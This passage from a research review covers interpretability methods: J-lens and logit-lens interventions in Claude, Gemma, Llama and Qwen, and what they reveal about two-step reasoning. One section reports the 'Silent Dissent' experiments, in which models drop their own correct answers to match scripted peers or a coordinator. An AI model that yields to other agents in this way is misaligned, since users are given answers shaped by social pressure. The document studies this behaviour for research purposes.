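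This result is less surprising than it may seem, because Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from effects on what the model says, so its directions should be good at changing what Claude says it thought of. Two-step questions are a harder test because the middle step never appears in the output. For 90 such questions, they built vectors for the middle steps from other prompts that implied those steps, and split the vectors in the same way. Swapping the lens-readable part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the J-lens coordinates fixed.

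To test whether different computations use the same direction, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The full test had 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the expected answer the top prediction, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the number swaps did.

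Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the hidden state. The swap formula helps explain why. The size of the change depends on c(s) − c(t), so swapping "three" for "five" changes very little if the state contains hardly any of the "three" direction. The number results could mean that Claude computes with small numbers without using a form the lens can read, or that it stores them along directions that don't match their tokens.

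The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words Claude was already likely to output. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to nearly zero. Scores on the MMLU exam hardly changed. The removal lowered accuracy on maths problems much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, probably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have had to keep in its hidden states.

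The effect of removing a word also depends on depth. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the country, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different one. Removing the word between 75% and 92% made Claude less likely to say France in both tasks. A test at only one of these depths would have missed the effect at the other.

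### The same word at two positions

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested where a model uses a word that is readable at more than one token. They gave the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens showed "Texas" among its top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the final "is" from layer 23.

Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across 40 such pairs, the swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random changes never did. The same kind of swap at the final token worked at most 8% of the time. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California", so the change affected the output, but the model didn't look up the capital.

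Zahedi and colleagues found when the information moved by copying whole states from a run about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer at layers up to 24, while copying the state at the final token changed it only from layer 25 on. By layer 25, the final position therefore held whatever the model needed for its answer, and a researcher who changed the state at "Dallas" only from that layer on would have wrongly concluded that the city didn't matter.

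Zahedi and colleagues also found that the two lenses' directions suit different interventions. To make Gemma output a chosen word, they added the word's direction at the final token. The logit lens direction worked for at least 90% of prompts from layers 6 to 8 on, depending on the task, while the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 on. They also swapped one country for another at the country's own token, when the model still had to reason from it. The J-lens direction succeeded 73% of the time at its best layer, and the logit lens direction succeeded 2% of the time at the same layer. The two directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher used the wrong lens's direction.

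### Two-step questions in Llama

Two studies from 2024 tested whether models, including Llama models, find the unstated middle step of a question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, by Yang and colleagues, introduced TwoHopFact, the collection of two-step statements that Ni and Zou later used. According to Ni and Zou's summary of this research, models often find the middle step internally. Biran and colleagues found in *Hopping Too Late* that models sometimes find it too late to take the second step.

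An intermediate answer can appear too late for the model to use, because each layer runs only once per token. Suppose a Llama model looks up countries' capitals in layers 15 to 20, but "Spain" becomes available only at layer 22. A lens would correctly show "Spain" there, but the model could still fail to answer "Madrid" because the lookup layers would have already run.

In *Silent Dissent*, the study with scripted peers, Ni and Zou corrected for words that appear by chance. Their control for each case was a middle step from another fact of the same kind that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and their score is

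score = average over the chosen layers of [hit(original) − hit(control)]

where a hit is 1 if the J-lens ranks one of the entity's tokens in the top 100 and 0 otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they read layers 17 to 23, counting from 0. If "Spain" were in the top 100 at four of these seven layers and the control country at one, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43. Averaged over many cases, Llama's scores were:

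| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama answers alone | 0.48 |
| Three peers agree with it | 0.52 |
| Peers agree, but one mentions a different middle step | 0.20 |
| Llama switches to the peers' answer, with its earlier answer visible | 0.03 |
| Llama switches, with its earlier answer hidden | 0.25 |
| Llama gives the peers' answer without having answered before | 0.39 |
| Llama switches in an unscripted debate between copies of itself | 0.20 |
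| A coordinator tells Llama what to answer | 0.00 |

The other rows make it doubtful that the 0.03 means Llama had dropped the fact behind its first answer. The score also fell, to 0.20, when a peer merely mentioned another middle step and Llama kept its answer. When a coordinator dictated the answer, Llama didn't need to work anything out, so a score of zero there doesn't show that it had lost the fact. The unscripted result comes from only 29 cases from 22 facts.

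None of these scores shows that Llama uses the middle step. To test whether it does, Ni and Zou took cases in which a model had switched to the peers' answer. They added the J-lens direction for the original middle step, such as "Spain", at the last token of the prompt, and counted a success if the most likely next token became the first token of the original answer.

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
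|---|---|---|
| Original middle step | 41% | 19% |
| Middle step of an unrelated fact | 8% | 9% |
| Random direction | 6% | 5% |

These figures are for a strength of α = 0.2, which Ni and Zou chose after seeing that it worked best. For the larger Qwen, the unrelated middle step accounts for almost half of the effect, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures meet. The original middle step worked at most 4% of the time in Gemma-4-E4B-it, no better than the unrelated one, and never worked in Llama.

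Llama's zero isn't strong evidence that it doesn't use the middle step. As a check, Ni and Zou added the direction for the original answer itself, which worked 66–98% of the time across the four models, so their method can change Llama's output. But they ran this test on Llama only with its earlier answer visible, the condition in which the middle step was barely readable. They also changed the state only at the last token, where Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping the state rarely changed Gemma's answer even though the state was readable. Ni and Zou's results therefore show that Llama's middle step is sometimes decodable, but don't establish whether Llama uses it.

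### How these tests can mislead

A hidden state after an intervention may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Adding a perpendicular vector with α = 0.2 turns the state by about 11 degrees, and α = 0.8 turns it by about 39. At the higher strengths in Ni and Zou's test, the original middle step stopped bringing back the answer in the Qwen models, while random directions brought it back more often than at lower strengths. The J-lens swaps that worked on simple facts in Gemma moved the state by only 1–5% of its length. Removing a component can be just as disruptive, as with the massive activations in Llama-2 7B, so replacing it with its average value is often a better test.

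Searching a whole grid for an expected word can also turn up matches by chance. Suppose an unrelated country has a 2% chance of reaching the top 100 at any one layer and position. In a grid of 32 layers and ten positions, it would appear in about six of the 320 cells. Six appearances of "Spain" would look like a pattern to a researcher who expected it. The 2% is realistic, since Ni and Zou's control entities reached the top 100 in 2–5% of readings in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with less than 0.1% for a randomly chosen token. The control should therefore be the same kind of word as the expected one, such as another country, rather than a random token.

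Ni and Zou limited this problem by choosing their layers on one set of facts and testing on another that shared no middle steps with the first. They recorded the choices before testing each model. Still, the result for Llama's switched answers depends on the cut-off. The score is 0.00 if only the top 10 tokens count, 0.03 for the top 100 and 0.21 for the top 500. Without a cut-off, the J-lens ranked the original middle step about 3.5 times higher than the control on average, so some trace of it remained.

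Repeated items can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ni and Zou's 54 switched cases for Qwen3.5-4B involved only 18 different middle steps. When they grouped cases with the same middle step and corrected for the number of tests, 14 of their 15 planned results held up. The exception was the claim that Llama represented the middle step behind the peers' wrong answer.

A lens can also miss a concept that the model uses. Zahedi and colleagues tried to change the input word in antonym and English-to-French tasks. The J-lens swap worked at most 1% of the time at its best layer, but copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked 80% of the time for antonyms and 88% for translation. So the state contained the word, in a form that the J-lens directions didn't capture. Words with more dictionary senses tended to be harder to read. The researchers suggest that averaging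 over contexts preserves the consistent effect of a name such as "France" but blurs a word such as "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used.

Before relying on a negative result, researchers can check whether the readout finds something they know is there. Ni and Zou originally wanted to read the letter of a model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question. As a check, they told the model to report a different letter. The readout ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because this readout would have made every model appear to have sincerely changed its answer, they read the middle step instead.

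### The minimum evidence for use

*J-Space* calls for three kinds of evidence before anyone claims to have found a concept in a model: a way to identify it, a causal role, and use of the same representation in different contexts. The first two are enough for the narrower claim that a model uses a concept on one kind of prompt, but both need controls.

To show that "Texas" is decodable, a researcher needs it to rank above other states at layers and positions she chose in advance. To show that the model uses "Texas", she then needs an intervention that meets these conditions:

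- The change is small enough that the model still works normally on unrelated text.
- Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives "Sacramento". An answer of "California", or a wrong answer of some other kind, isn't enough.
- Changes of the same size along random directions, and along the directions for other states, don't give "Sacramento".
- The effect doesn't come from overlap with the directions for "Austin" and "Sacramento", for example because it appears at an earlier layer than the effect of swapping the capitals directly.

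If the intervention fails, the same method must work on a comparable concept at that layer and position before a researcher can conclude that the model doesn't use "Texas" there. Copying the whole hidden state is a further check. If copying changes the answer and swapping the lens direction doesn't, the position matters, but the lens direction may have missed the relevant part of the state.

A positive result applies only to the layers, positions and prompts she tested. To claim that the model has a general representation of Texas, she would also need the same swap to work on questions about the state's governor, its largest city or its neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this with country swaps in Claude, which worked 42 times out of 48 across four kinds of question.
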